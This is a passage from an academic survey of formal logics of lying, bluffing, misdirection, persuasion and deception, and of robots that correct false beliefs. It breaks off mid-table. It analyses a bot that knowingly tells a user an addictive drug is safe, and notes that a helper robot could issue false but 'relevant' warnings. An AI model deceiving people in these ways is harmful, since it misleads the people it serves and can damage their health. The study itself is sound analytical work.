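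Moore sentences complicate the definition of a successful lie. Suppose the shop is shut and Ann tells Bob, "The shop is open and you don't know it." Her lie works if Bob comes to believe that the shop is open, but he cannot then consistently believe her whole sentence. Van Ditmarsch's *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* therefore defines a lie by how it changes the model, and does not require the hearer always to end up believing the announced formula.

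### Private announcements

A truthful public announcement only removes possibilities, but a private one can add them because the people who miss it keep their old beliefs while someone else's change.

Suppose the shop is open, neither Ann nor Bob knows whether it is, and Carol whispers to Ann that it is open. The event model has the same shape as the one for Anne's secret move of the marble. The actual event, *whisper*, has the precondition p, and the other event is *nothing*. From *whisper*, Ann's arrow leads back to *whisper* and Bob's leads to *nothing*. Product update turns the two worlds into three: (w, *whisper*), (w, *nothing*) and (v, *nothing*). Ann's only arrow from the actual world, (w, *whisper*), leads back to it, so she believes p. Bob's arrows lead to the other two worlds, so he is still unsure whether the shop is open. Ann is unsure at both of those worlds, so Bob believes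 that she is unsure too.

Bob now has a false belief about Ann, although nobody has said anything false. Secrecy alone can mislead people about what others believe, but to mislead Bob about the shop itself, someone has to lie to him or arrange for him to miss something.

### Truth-telling, lying and bluffing

Deleting worlds does not work for lies, because if the announced formula φ is false, the actual world is deleted too. In 1997, Jelle Gerbrandy and Willem Groeneveld proposed keeping all the worlds and deleting only the arrows that lead to worlds where φ is false. If φ is true, the same formulas are true at the actual world under either method. If φ is false, the actual world remains, but no hearer considers it possible any more.

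The speaker in this system is an outsider to the model, whom van Ditmarsch compares to a god or a devil who is never uncertain about anything. Ann, by contrast, has beliefs of her own, and Bob has beliefs about them. Modelling her lie that p as an outsider's false announcement of B_a p would delete her arrows as well as Bob's. She believes ¬p, so her arrows lead only to worlds where B_a p is false. She would lose them all and be left with inconsistent beliefs.

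Van Ditmarsch's logic of agent announcements therefore treats speaker and addressee differently. The speaker keeps all her arrows. The addressee keeps only those that lead to worlds where the speaker believes φ. This happens whether she is sincere or not, and only the precondition differs:

| Announcement of φ by a | Notation | Precondition |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful | true_a φ | B_a φ |
| Lying | lie_a φ | B_a ¬φ |
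| Bluffing | bluff_a φ | ¬(B_a φ ∨ B_a ¬φ) |

"Truthful" means sincere here, so an honestly mistaken speaker makes a truthful announcement, and a liar whose statement happens to be correct is still lying. Van Ditmarsch deliberately leaves out the intention to deceive, which many definitions of lying require. He also considered requiring that the hearer find the lie possible, but decided against it because a liar may not know what the hearer finds possible.

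Two axioms describe what a lie does to beliefs, one for the addressee b and one for the speaker a:

- [lie_a φ]B_b ψ ↔ (B_a ¬φ → B_b [true_a φ]ψ)
- [lie_a φ]B_a ψ ↔ (B_a ¬φ → B_a [lie_a φ]ψ)

When Ann lies to Bob, he reasons about the consequences of a sincere announcement, while she reasons about the consequences of a lie. If she bluffs instead, the precondition changes and she reasons about the consequences of a bluff, but Bob still takes the announcement to be sincere.

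The line between lying and bluffing depends on wording. If Ann has no idea whether the shop is open and says "It's open", she is bluffing. If she says "I believe it's open", she is lying according to the table, because by axiom 5 she believes that she does not believe it. But both statements change Bob's beliefs in the same way. Van Ditmarsch prefers to call both bluffs, and he shows how to rewrite announced formulas so that the two are classified the same way.

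### A lie step by step

Suppose now that the shop is shut. Ann knows this, and Bob is unsure but takes it for granted that Ann knows whether it is open. She tells him that it is open. The model has two worlds:

| World | p | Ann's arrow | Bob's arrows before the lie | Bob's arrow after the lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w (the actual world) | false | to w | to w and v | to v |
| v | true | to v | to w and v | to v |

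At w, Ann's only arrow leads to w, where p is false. B_a ¬p is therefore true, so the announcement is a lie. To update the model, we check where Ann believes p. She does at v but not at w, so Bob loses his arrows to w. Ann keeps both of hers. We can now evaluate four formulas at w:

- B_b p is true, because Bob's arrow leads to v, where the shop is open. He believes the lie.
- B_b B_a p is true, because Bob's arrow leads to v and Ann's leads from v back to v. He thinks she was sincere.
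- B_a B_b p is true, because Ann's arrow stays at w and Bob's leads from there to v. She is aware that he believes her.
- B_a ¬p is true, because Ann's arrow stays at w. She does not believe her own lie.

B_a B_b B_a p is also true, so Ann believes that Bob believes that she believes what she said. Every arrow from v leads back to v, so Bob believes it is common belief between them that the shop is open.

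By the addressee's axiom, B_b p holds after the lie exactly when B_b [true_a p]p held before it. Since [true_a p]p is equivalent to B_a p → p, the lie works only if Bob already believed that if Ann thinks the shop is open, it is open. The update rule makes him assume that Ann is sincere, but the model must already include his trust in her competence. If he had thought she might be mistaken, he would have concluded only that she thinks the shop is open. Van Ditmarsch suggests that a liar is in a good position when it is common knowledge that she is informed about φ and the hearer is not, as is the case with Ann and Bob.

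The final model has the same arrows as the one for Sally's marble, with Ann in place of Anne and Bob in place of Sally. Van Ditmarsch lists this among the limits of his approach, because the logic cannot distinguish a lie from an event that two agents merely observe differently. Holding Ann responsible for Bob's mistake requires a record of who did what.

### Lying about what one knows

Agents can also lie about their own knowledge, and van Ditmarsch uses an old riddle to show how. Anne and Bill each privately hear a natural number, possibly 0. It is common knowledge that the two numbers are one apart. Anne's number is 2, so she knows Bill's is 1 or 3. Bill's number is 3, so he knows Anne's is 2 or 4.

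Anne truthfully says, "I do not know your number." This rules out her having 0, since she would then know that Bill has 1. Bill lies in reply, "I know your number." From Anne's point of view he could be telling the truth, because if he had 1, he would have learned from her remark that she has 2 and not 0. She concludes that he has 1 and says, sincerely but mistakenly, "I know your number."

Her mistake reveals her number to Bill. If Anne had 4, Bill would have 3 or 5, and she would realise that he could not know her number. Since she believed him, she must have 2. Bill now knows her number, so his statement, which was a lie when he made it, is now true.

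Suppose instead that Anne opens with the lie "I know your number." Only someone with 0 could know the other's number at this point, and Bill, who has 3, is certain that she has 2 or 4, so he does not believe her. Anne could not have foreseen this, because if Bill had 1, he would have believed her and wrongly concluded that she had 0.

### Three kinds of hearer

Bill disbelieves the announcement because Anne does not know his number at either world he considers possible. The update deletes his arrows to both worlds and leaves him with none. He then believes everything, including contradictions, because no world is left where a formula could be false. This violates axiom D. A true announcement can have the same effect if the hearer wrongly believes it is false. Van Ditmarsch describes three kinds of hearer, who respond to such announcements differently.

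**Credulous hearers** accept everything they are told, even if it makes their beliefs inconsistent. The agent announcements described so far assume that hearers are credulous. These announcements work well as long as the hearer considers it possible that the speaker is sincere.

**Sceptical hearers** reject an announcement if they already believe the opposite. A sceptical Bill still thinks that Anne has 2 or 4. His beliefs about her beliefs change, because he now considers it possible that she considers it possible that he believed her. This gives him an informal reason to think that she has 2, since with 4 she would have known that her lie would fail. The update does not produce this conclusion, because it does not include the assumption that people avoid lies they know will fail.

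A public announcement can also change the nested beliefs of someone who rejects it. If I am sure that p is false but think you may be undecided, then after p is announced I have to consider it possible that you now believe p.

**Revising hearers** accept the announcement and give up any beliefs that conflict with it. Logicians represent them with plausibility models, in which each agent ranks the worlds they cannot tell apart by how plausible they are. An agent believes what is true at the most plausible of these worlds and knows what is true at all of them. New information can then change a belief just by changing the ranking.

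Suppose again that the shop is shut and Ann knows it. This time Bob also believes that it is shut, but he has not ruled out that it is open. He ranks w above v. Ann tells him that it is open. The event model contains a sincere, a bluffing and a lying announcement, and Bob ranks these too. Van Ditmarsch makes sincerity the most plausible and lying the least, which he calls about as charitable as a hearer can be. When worlds and events combine, the ranking of the events takes priority, and the ranking of the worlds only breaks ties:

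1. At w Ann believes that the shop is shut, so only the lie can happen there. This gives the pair (w, *lie*).
2. At v Ann believes that it is open, so only the sincere announcement can happen there. This gives the pair (v, *sincere*).
3. Bob finds *sincere* more plausible than *lie*, so he now ranks (v, *sincere*) above (w, *lie*).

Bob has changed his mind without contradicting himself. The world where Ann lied is still in his model as the less plausible alternative. If he walks past the shop and sees that it is shut, (v, *sincere*) disappears, and he realises that Ann knew it was shut when she spoke. If Bob had known from the start that the shop was shut and that Ann knew it, his model would have had no world in which she was sincere, and he would have recognised the lie at once.

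The revising hearer is the best of the three for most models of deception, because people give up beliefs when someone they trust contradicts them. But even a revising Bob will trust the next announcement just as much. Van Ditmarsch notes that agents in his logics can detect lies but do not adapt their strategies afterwards, and that they believe a lie either completely or not at all. He suggests further research on keeping a history of past lies.

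### Announcements that only raise doubts

A deceiver can sometimes succeed by making the hearer unsure of something true, without making them believe anything false. *Belief Contraction in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (Belardinelli and Zhang, 2026) studies how an announcement can have this effect. For example, Alice believes she locked her office door. Bob tells her it might be open, and she no longer has a view either way. Logicians call this loss of belief "contraction".

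Arrow deletion cannot produce this change, because Alice has to consider a possibility that she had ruled out. Belardinelli and Zhang prove that plausibility updates cannot produce it either. At first Alice finds the world with the locked door more plausible than the one with the open door. To suspend judgement, she would have to find an open-door world and a locked-door world equally plausible, and more plausible than all others. An update can reverse the order of the two worlds, but it cannot make them equally plausible. If the events paired with them differ in plausibility, the world with the more plausible event ranks higher. If the events are equally plausible, the old ranking still applies, and the locked-door world ranks higher.

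Belardinelli and Zhang go back to ordinary Kripke models and add arrows. After an announcement that φ might be false, an agent who believed φ gets new arrows to all worlds where φ is false. An agent who already doubted φ gets no new arrows, because they could remove beliefs that the announcement gave no reason to drop. Alice then has arrows to both worlds, so she believes neither that the door is open nor that it is locked. Belardinelli and Zhang also extend the rule to private announcements, so a speaker can make one person doubt without the others noticing.

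The rule adds every world where φ is false, however far-fetched. If the model contains a world where the door is open and the building is on fire, Alice will no longer be sure that there is no fire. A plausibility ranking could keep such worlds out of her beliefs, but the usual way of updating the ranking cannot make her undecided about the door. A realistic model of someone who sows doubt would have to combine the rule with a plausibility ranking.

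### Invented agents and false appearances

*Changing Agents and Ascribing Beliefs in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (Singh, Lodaya and Khemani, 2022) models lies about who exists, whereas the earlier examples were lies about a fact or someone's knowledge. Its main example is the children's book *The Gruffalo*, in which a mouse scares off a fox by inventing a monster. Standard event models cannot represent this lie because they have a fixed set of agents. Singh and colleagues add two kinds of arrow, which introduce or remove an agent when an event happens. An agent exists at a world if at least one of its arrows starts there.

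The model represents the mouse's lie as two events, one as the mouse sees it and one as the fox sees it. Only the fox's event introduces the gruffalo. Afterwards, the gruffalo has arrows at the worlds the fox considers possible but none at the actual world. The fox also has beliefs about what the gruffalo believes, although the mouse does not think the gruffalo exists.

The modeller also has to decide what a new agent believes. By default, a new agent adopts the beliefs shared by everyone who witnesses its arrival. For example, if a security guard believes p and the residents of a dormitory do not, a new warden starts out undecided about p. The gruffalo's belief about eating foxes comes from the mouse's story instead.

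Deceivers can also mislead people without words, as in misdirection, which Icard and Fervari analyse in *Beyond the Spell* (2024). Their main example is a conjuring trick called the French Drop, in which the magician pretends to pass a coin from her left hand to her right but keeps it hidden in the left. They separate seeing from believing because people can see something without forming a belief about it. They introduce atomic propositions o_a p, "a observes that p", which may be true even when p is false. Nobody can observe both p and ¬p at once.

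Their logic has truthful and untruthful versions of two actions, telling and showing. Telling changes only the arrows, whereas showing also changes what the spectators observe. In one example, p is true and a observes this, but b is unsure what either of them observes. Agent a then falsely shows ¬p. Afterwards p is still true, but b observes ¬p and believes that a observes ¬p too. The action has misled b about both p and a's view of p, as a successful lie would.

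The logic includes the false observation in the action's postcondition, so it describes what a successful trick does but does not explain why the trick succeeds. It also has the problem of credulous hearers, since an update can leave a spectator with no arrows, a limitation Icard and Fervari accept.

### Lies that become true

Bill's lie about knowing Anne's number became true in the course of the conversation. Ågotnes and colleagues ask which false statements become true just because someone announces them. They use Gerbrandy and Groeneveld's arrow deletion with a speaker outside the model, so a lie is simply an announcement of something false. This gives four kinds of formula:

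| Before the announcement | After it | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | successful | p |
| true | false | self-refuting | p ∧ ¬B_b p |
| false | true | true lie | p ∨ B_b p |
| false | false | impossible lie | p |

The plain statement p appears twice because announcing it never changes whether the shop is open. The true lie is "The shop is open, or you believe it is." Suppose the shop is shut and Bob does not believe it is open, so both halves are false. By axiom 5, Bob believes that he does not believe it, so B_b p is false at every world he considers possible. Among those worlds, the announced sentence is therefore true only where the shop is open, and Bob keeps only his arrows to those worlds. He now believes the shop is open, which makes the second half of the sentence true.

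This works whenever the sentence is false, provided agents are aware of their own beliefs. Ågotnes and colleagues prove that without any conditions on the arrows, no formula that can be false is guaranteed to become true this way. Bob's beliefs also stay consistent as long as he considered it possible that the shop was open.

Announcing "The shop is open and you believe it is" to Bob has a different effect. If the shop is shut, the sentence stays false. If the shop is open and Bob is unsure, the sentence becomes true, but only because it is false at every world he considers possible, so he loses all his arrows and believes everything.

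A statement can come true after someone reads or hears it, but for reasons unrelated to its content. In a Chinese legend, the general Sun Bin carves "Pang Juan dies under this tree" into a trunk. His enemy Pang Juan lights a torch to read it, which gives away his position, and he dies there in an ambush. Ågotnes and colleagues point out that any other inscription would have had the same effect.

They also adapt a Chinese folktale in which the content of the lies does matter. Zhu Yingtai and Liang Shanbo are secretly in love, and each will go to a party only if the other is going. Neither plans to go. Their friend Mei lies to each of them privately, telling Yingtai that Shanbo will be there and Shanbo that Yingtai will. Afterwards, Yingtai believes that Shanbo is going and that he is unsure whether she is. Shanbo likewise believes that Yingtai is going and that she is unsure whether he is.

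Each of them then decides to go. Ågotnes and colleagues model Yingtai's decision as a private event whose postcondition makes "Yingtai goes" true exactly if she believes that Shanbo is going, and they model Shanbo's decision the same way. Mei's lies changed only her friends' beliefs, but both lies came true when her friends acted on those beliefs. Because nobody has announced either decision, each friend expects the other to be surprised.

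## From changed beliefs to changed desires and actions

Mei's lies came true only because the modeller had written into the event model how Yingtai and Shanbo would act on their beliefs. A general theory has to derive such decisions from people's beliefs, desires and abilities. When a deceiver changes a hearer's belief to make the hearer act, the new belief has to change how the hearer rates the available options, and the new rating has to lead to a different choice. *Influencing Choices by Changing Beliefs* (Bonnet, Leturc and colleagues, 2021) covers all these steps in a single logic.

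### Good, bad and neutral futures

In their logic, every possible world belongs to a moment and has a history, the sequence of actions that all agents will take from that moment on. Worlds that belong to the same moment represent different ways things could go from there. The formula □φ means that φ is true in every history still open at the current moment, and ◇φ means that it is true in at least one. Xφ means that φ will be true after the next step. The formula choose(a_i) means that agent i does a next, so ◇choose(a_i) means that i can do a.

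Each history is good, bad or neutral for each agent. To keep this simple, Bonnet and colleagues assume that every agent likes one thing and dislikes one thing:

| | Avoids what they dislike | Suffers what they dislike |
|---|---|---|
| **Gets what they like** | good | neutral |
| **Misses what they like** | neutral | bad |

Each agent considers some histories possible and some of those plausible. Agent i knows what is true in all the possible histories and believes what is true in all the plausible ones. The operator K_i covers only what i knows before making a choice, so K_i φ has to hold whatever i does next. A second operator, K_i^post, covers what i knows given the action it has chosen. A driver who could still turn either way at a junction does not know in the first sense that she will turn left, but once she has decided to, she knows it in the second sense.

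Agents choose by one of two rules. An optimist picks an action whose best plausible outcome is at least as good as that of every other available action. A pessimist compares the worst plausible outcomes instead. If one action could turn out well or badly and another is certain to be neutral, the optimist picks the first and the pessimist picks the second. Since the logic has no probabilities, the optimist takes the risk however small the chance of success, as long as success is plausible.

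The two rules call for different lies. An optimist will do action *a* if she thinks that *a* might turn out well and that no other action will. To get a pessimist to do *a*, a deceiver has to convince her that *a* cannot turn out badly and that every other action might.

### Persuasion, influence and deception

The definitions use an operator from STIT ("sees to it that"), a logic of agency. The formula [i:dstit]φ means that i's chosen action guarantees φ whatever the others do, and that φ was not inevitable. [j:rstit]φ means that if j is rational, j's action guarantees φ. Influence has an optimistic and a pessimistic version, depending on which kind of rationality j has.

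| Term | Definition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Persuades(i, j, φ) | K_i^post [i:dstit] X B_j φ | i knowingly ensures that j will believe φ |
| Influences(i, j, φ) | K_i^post [i:dstit] X [j:rstit] φ | i knowingly ensures that j, if rational, will bring about φ |
| Deceives(i, j, φ) | Persuades(i, j, φ) ∧ B_i X¬φ | i persuades j of φ while believing that φ will be false |

Persuasion includes getting j to keep a belief that j would otherwise have dropped, and it can be entirely honest. Agent i can also influence j without persuasion by adding or removing options, which Bonnet and colleagues call regimentation. Many definitions of manipulation require concealment, but i can influence j without hiding anything.

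Their main theorem connects persuasion with influence. Write B̂_j φ for "j finds φ plausible", that is, ¬B_j ¬φ. Let ψ stand for the following formula:

B̂_j(choose(a_j) ∧ good_j) ∧ (choose(b_j) → ¬good_j) for every action b other than a

In words, j finds it plausible that doing a will turn out well, and no other action will. The theorem is then:

Persuades(i, j, ψ) ∧ K_i X(j is an optimist ∧ ◇choose(a_j)) → Influences(i, j, choose(a_j))

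Once i has persuaded j of ψ, the best plausible outcome of a is good, while that of any other action is at most neutral. An optimist who can do a will therefore do it.

The proof has a gap, however. Influence requires that j's choice was not inevitable, but persuasion guarantees only that j's new belief was not inevitable. Suppose a diner expects the soup to be neutral for him and everything else on the menu to be bad. If a waiter convinces him that the soup is good, the waiter has persuaded him but has not influenced his choice, because the diner would have ordered the soup anyway. The theorem needs the further premise that j might otherwise have chosen differently.

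Deception comes in three forms, depending on what the deceiver thinks it will do to the hearer. Each definition adds a condition to Deceives(i, j, φ):

| Form | Added condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Malevolent | B_i X(B_j φ → bad_j) | A website assures gamblers that they are certain to win. |
| Benevolent | B_i X(B_j φ → good_j) | An atheist philosopher tells people that good behaviour will get them into heaven. |
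| Reckless | ¬K_i^post X(B_j φ → good_j) ∧ ¬K_i^post X(B_j φ → bad_j) | A politician promises that Brexit will fund the health service, without knowing whether Brexit would be good for the voters. |

A fourth definition covers what Bonnet and colleagues call smooth-talking, in which i persuades j of φ without knowing whether φ is true. Their example is a journalist who spreads a rumour with no idea whether it is true.

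These definitions classify some lies in ways one would not want. Recklessness and smooth-talking depend on what the speaker does not know, so a deceiver who believes, without knowing, that a lie will do harm is both malevolent and reckless. The arrow in the definition of malevolence is a material conditional, so the belief does not have to cause the harm. If a nurse comforts a dying patient with a lie, the lie counts as malevolent if the nurse expects the patient's future to be bad in any case.

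### The bot, John and Ann

Bonnet and colleagues apply the logic to a story about John, who looks online for medical advice about his back pain. A bot recommends a drug and tells him it will remove all pain and cause no dependency, although the bot knows the drug is addictive. John starts taking it. His wife Ann finds out that the pills are dangerous and removes them from the closet, so John stops taking them.

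The formal version has nine premises:

1. The bot knows that John believes this: if the bot recommends the drug, he will be free of pain exactly if he takes it.
2. The bot knows that John also believes that if the bot recommends the drug, taking it will not make him addicted.
3. The bot and Ann know that John considers a future good exactly if it is free of both pain and addiction.
4. The bot knows that it is recommending the drug and that John is aware of this.
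5. The bot knows that John has the drug, that Ann is not hiding it yet and that John can choose not to take it.
6. At the next step, Ann knows that she is hiding the drug.
7. Ann knows that at that step John may have the drug and be able to take it.
8. The bot knows that John will be an optimist.
9. The bot knows that taking the drug leads to addiction, and that John's future is bad exactly if he is addicted.

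When the bot recommends the drug, John concludes from the beliefs in premises 1 to 3 that taking it will make his future good. If he doesn't take it, he will still be in pain, which is not good. Taking the drug is his only good option, so as an optimist he takes it, and the bot has influenced him by persuasion.

Then Ann hides the pills. Doing nothing is now John's only option, and an agent's only option counts as rational for optimists and pessimists alike. Ann has therefore influenced him by regimentation, without needing to change his mind about the drug, which he may still think is harmless. With premise 9, Bonnet and colleagues also derive that the bot deceived John malevolently. He believes he will take the drug without becoming addicted, while the bot knows that he will become addicted and that this is bad for him.

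### Problems with the drug example

Premises 4 and 6 need repair. Both use K, and anything an agent knows in this sense holds whatever the agent chooses. If the bot knows in advance that it is recommending the drug, it cannot do otherwise, and the same is true of Ann and the pills. But the definition of influence excludes inevitable results, so an agent with only one option cannot influence anybody. Taken literally, these premises rule out the conclusions that Bonnet and colleagues draw from them. One can fix this by stating both choices as plain facts and adding that the bot and Ann could have acted otherwise, and that John might not have taken the drug without the recommendation.

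John's awareness of the recommendation follows from the update, so it does not need a premise. After each step, the update keeps only the histories in which the agents did what they actually did, so everyone learns what everyone else has just done. This is a serious restriction for a theory of deception, because in this logic Anne could not move the marble without Sally noticing.

The recommendation has no content in the model. It is an action that changes no physical facts, and John's reaction to it comes entirely from premises 1 and 2. The modeller has to supply John's conclusion, whereas in van Ditmarsch's logic of lying the update works out what a credulous hearer concludes from the announced formula.

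Premise 9 also fits badly with the three-valued scale. John likes being free of pain and dislikes being addicted. If the drug relieves his pain, his future contains both something he likes and something he dislikes, so it is neutral on the scale, but Premise 9 makes it bad. The premise and the scale are consistent only if the drug does not relieve his pain.

Suppose that the drug does work and John knows the whole truth about it. Taking it and refusing it are then both neutral, because he will be either addicted but free of pain or in pain but not addicted. Either choice would be rational, so honest advice would give him no reason to refuse the drug. If the bot knew that the drug worked, its lie would not be malevolent either. The logic needs a finer scale of values to express that addiction is worse than back pain. Bonnet and colleagues plan a quantitative version with degrees of belief,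 but that alone would not solve this problem.

The logic cannot represent failed attempts at deception, as the paper acknowledges. Even a successful attempt counts only if the persuader knows that the action will produce the belief. A liar who only hopes that the victim will believe the lie is not a deceiver by this definition, even if the victim does believe it.

We also do not know exactly how hard it is to reason in this logic. Bonnet and colleagues conjecture that a computer can check whether a formula is satisfiable using memory polynomial in the formula's length, which would put the problem in the class PSPACE. They sketch a proof strategy but leave the proof to future work. We do know that the problem is at least as hard as any in PSPACE, because the logic contains ordinary epistemic logic for several agents.

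### When beliefs change and ultimate wants do not

The update never changes whether a history is good, bad or neutral for an agent. Both before and after the bot recommends the drug, John wants to be free of pain and addiction. The recommendation changes only which action he thinks will achieve this, so deception works by using someone's existing wants against them.

People still describe such cases as changes of preference. Lang and van der Torre (2008), in *From Belief Change to Preference Change*, give the example of someone who wants to eat the sushi on a plate, learns that the fish is old and no longer wants to. Their model ranks worlds twice, once by how plausible they are and once by how much the agent likes them:

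| World | Preference | Plausibility before the news | Plausibility after the news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eats, and the fish is fresh | best | high | low |
| Does not eat, and the fish is fresh | middle | high | low |
| Does not eat, and the fish is old | middle | low | high |
| Eats, and the fish is old | worst | low | high |

To decide whether the agent prefers eating, we compare the most plausible world where she eats with the most plausible world where she doesn't. Before the news, the fish is fresh in both worlds, so she prefers to eat. Afterwards, the fish is old in both, so she prefers not to. The preference column hasn't changed. Decision theorists describe the same process in numbers. The probabilities change but the utilities of the outcomes don't, so the expected utilities of the actions change.

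Lang and van der Torre point out that the description depends on which propositions the model includes. If it has a proposition for eating but none for freshness, there are only two states, and the agent's preference between them really has reversed. Whether John's ultimate wants stay fixed therefore depends partly on how finely the model describes the outcomes.

They also ask when news should leave preferences unchanged. One natural principle is that an agent who learns only what she already believed keeps her preferences, so her preferences change only if something surprises her. Only some rules for revising beliefs satisfy this principle. The rankings in their counterexample would fit a woman who usually carries an umbrella and expects to stay dry. She prefers to carry it because she thinks she would get wet without it. Then she hears that she will stay dry today, which she already believed.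 If she now thinks that she would stay dry even without the umbrella, she prefers to leave it at home. A speaker can therefore reverse someone's preference by telling them something they already believe.

### Changing what someone wants

A bot could also get John to take the drug by making him stop minding addiction, which would change how he ranks the outcomes themselves. Lang and van der Torre mention a harmless example, in which someone tires of one brand of mustard and comes to prefer another.

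*Dynamic logic of preference upgrade* (van Benthem and Liu, 2006) models how commands and suggestions change an agent's preferences, which are represented as an ordering of worlds from worse to better. After the command "See to it that φ", the agent prefers worlds where φ is true to worlds where it is false. A milder suggestion, such as "Let's take a trip!", can turn indifference into a preference for the trip, but it does not make the two options comparable if the agent could not compare them before. As with announcements, reduction axioms let a program rewrite a question about preferences after a command or suggestion as a question about the situation before it. The logic can also represent conflicting commands and regret.

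A command does not always make the hearer want to obey. A soldier, for example, may hate an order but still have to carry it out. Yamada (2008), in *Logical dynamics of some speech acts that affect obligations and preferences*, therefore separates the conventional effect of issuing a command from an actual change in the hearer's preferences.

An ordering of worlds doesn't show why one world is better than another. Van Benthem and Liu's *Deontic Logic and Changing Preferences* therefore offers a second version of the theory, in which agents have explicit criteria ranked by priority. This could help a modeller specify what a persuader has changed, since adding a criterion is different from giving an existing one higher priority.

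Learning a fact can also lead an agent to revise its desires. In an example from Lorini's *A Qualitative Theory of Cognitive Attitudes and their Change* (2021), two autonomous vehicles meet at a crossroads. One learns that the other is an ambulance carrying a patient, and then ranks every situation in which the ambulance is not delayed above every situation in which it is. Lorini calls this a radical revision of desire. A conservative revision only moves the least desirable of the situations with a delay to the bottom of the ranking. Neither revision follows from the news alone, because plausibility and desirability are independent in this logic. The modeller has to specify that learning about the ambulance triggers a new desire.

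Lorini also sketches how desires could affect beliefs. A wishful thinker believes whatever she strongly desires unless she believes the opposite, which would make her easy to deceive. Suppose she strongly wants a miracle cure to work, and believes it doesn't only because a doctor told her so. A deceiver just has to make her doubt the doctor, as in Belardinelli and Zhang's announcements that only raise doubts. She will then believe in the cure without any evidence for it, because she wants it to work.

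De Lima, Lorini and colleagues (2024), in *A Computationally Grounded Framework for Cognitive Attitudes (extended version)*, go further and compute desires from beliefs. An agent desires α if its stored beliefs include "α leads to something good for me", and it is averse to α if they include "α leads to something bad for me". In their example, a boy called Bob believes that tidying his room is tiring and that being tired is bad, so he would rather not tidy up. His mother can say three things:

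- She can threaten to ban television if he doesn't tidy up.
- She can promise him chocolate crêpes if he does.
- She can assure him that tidying up won't necessarily make him tired.

Any two of these reverse his preference, but one alone only cancels it. For instance, the threat alone makes both options bad, and the promise alone gives tidying up a good side as well as a bad one.

Bob's mother doesn't change his basic likes and dislikes. In this framework, however, a deceiver could also make him believe that being tired is good, which would amount to a new desire. Whether that is a change of belief or a change in what Bob ultimately wants depends on an old philosophical dispute. On the Humean view, desires are separate from beliefs, while de Lima and colleagues side with the view that desires reduce to beliefs.

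### Correcting a false belief in time

A program that can predict how a false belief will lead to a bad choice can also use that prediction to help. In *Epistemic Proactivity via Reasoning about Beliefs and Expectations using Plausibility Models*, Bolander and Grosinger describe a robot, Rob, that tries to spare a woman, Hanna, unpleasant surprises. Hanna believes that a dispenser contains sugar when it contains salt, and that the car behind her house is red when it is blue. Rob should not correct every mistake, because some, like the colour of the car, may never matter. The salt matters if Hanna is about to put some in her coffee.

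To find out which mistakes matter, Rob has to compare what will happen with what Hanna expects now. Her later beliefs don't help, because once she has tasted the coffee she will know it is salty. Bolander and Grosinger therefore separate expectation from belief. Their plausibility models rank the outcomes by how plausible Hanna finds them beforehand, and record which ones she will be unable to tell apart afterwards.

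- E_h φ, "Hanna expects φ", is true if φ holds in the most plausible of all the outcomes she considers possible beforehand.
- B_h φ is true if φ holds in the most plausible of the outcomes that she cannot tell apart from the actual one afterwards.

She pours from the dispenser and takes a sip. She had expected the coffee to be sweet but now believes it is not, so both E_h *sweet* and B_h ¬*sweet* are true.

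The older operators do not express expectations well. Suppose Hanna is about to toss a coin that she thinks is biased towards heads. B_h[toss]*heads* is false, because it requires heads in every outcome she considers possible, even unlikely ones. [toss]E_h *heads* is true, because it requires heads only in the outcome she finds most plausible.

Now let U describe an outcome to avoid, such as Hanna's disgust at salty coffee. Given a sequence of actions that Rob expects, an announcement φ is relevant if it meets three conditions:

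1. U is false now.
2. After the actions, U will be true although Hanna expects it to be false.
3. If Hanna hears φ first, she will expect U in every case where the actions lead to it.

As a formula, with ⇑φ for the announcement, this is:

¬U ∧ [a_1; …; a_n](U ∧ E_h ¬U) ∧ [⇑φ; a_1; …; a_n](U → E_h U)

The announcement makes every world where φ is true more plausible to Hanna than every world where φ is false, without deleting any worlds. Before she pours, "It's salt" meets all three conditions. After she pours, "The coffee isn't sweet" meets them too. After the first sip, no announcement is relevant, because U is already true.

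Rob also has to decide when to speak. If he waits until Hanna has poured, he can stop her from tasting the coffee, but it is already ruined. If he speaks too early, he may be warning her when she has no plans to have coffee. In a longer example, Hanna's raincoat has fallen out of her backpack through a hole, and she will either go hiking or stay at home. Telling her about the hole is relevant only if she goes hiking. The best time is when she picks up the backpack, because Rob then knows that she is going and she can still easily fetch the coat. If he waited until she was on the mountain, she would have to go home to get it.

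Bolander and Grosinger prove that a program can, in polynomial time, decide whether a relevant announcement exists and find one if it does. The program looks for the worlds in which Hanna could escape U, given how she expects the actions to go. It then announces that none of these is the actual world. In the coffee example, the only such world is the one with sugar in the dispenser, so the announcement amounts to "It isn't sugar".

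The result requires U to be a plain fact, such as disgust, without belief or knowledge operators. The running time is polynomial in the size of the model after all the actions, but that size often grows much faster than the combined size of the initial model and the actions. The program may also produce an announcement that is longer than necessary, because finding the shortest relevant one can be much harder.

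Rob cannot correct every false expectation. If Hanna stays at home to read, her tablet will run out of battery, although she expects it to last. The tablet is charged now, so she has no false belief about its current state for Rob to correct. She is wrong about how reading will affect the battery, and Bolander and Grosinger leave announcements about the effects of actions to future work. They also take as given the sequence of actions, which a real robot would have to predict, and they have not yet implemented the system.

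Like the bot in the drug example, Rob changes Hanna's beliefs but not her desires. Relevance does not depend on what she does next, because Condition 3 requires only that she foresees the bad outcome. She may still drink the coffee. To predict her choice, Rob would need a rule like the ones for optimists and pessimists. U does not have to come from Hanna. Bolander and Grosinger suggest that if she is diabetic and wants to eat a whole cake, Rob could take her physician's preferences into account.

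The three conditions also do not require the announcement to be true. Suppose Hanna considers it possible that the dispenser contains pepper, which would be just as disgusting in coffee. Then "It's pepper" is a relevant announcement even though the dispenser contains salt, because it makes her expect disgust. Under the previous definitions, Rob would be deceiving her benevolently if he thought the lie would make her future good. To keep Rob honest, a designer has to add the condition that he believes φ.

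## Formal definitions of lying, deception and manipulation

If Rob had to believe whatever he announced, he couldn't lie to Hanna about pepper. But he could still mislead her with a true remark, or keep quiet about something he wants to hide from her. *A Formal Account of Dishonesty* (Sakama, Caminada and Herzig, 2014) defines lies, half-truths and silences separately, in a logic that adds intention and communication to belief.

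### Lies, bullshit, silence and half-truths

In this logic, I_a σ means that a intends σ, and C_ab σ means that a communicates σ to b, with or without words. Belief satisfies KD45, and agents are aware of what they intend and communicate. A speaker is sincere if C_ab σ ∧ B_a σ is true, so that a tells b something a believes. Dishonest agents do one of the following instead:

| Term | Formula | Example |
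|---|---|---|
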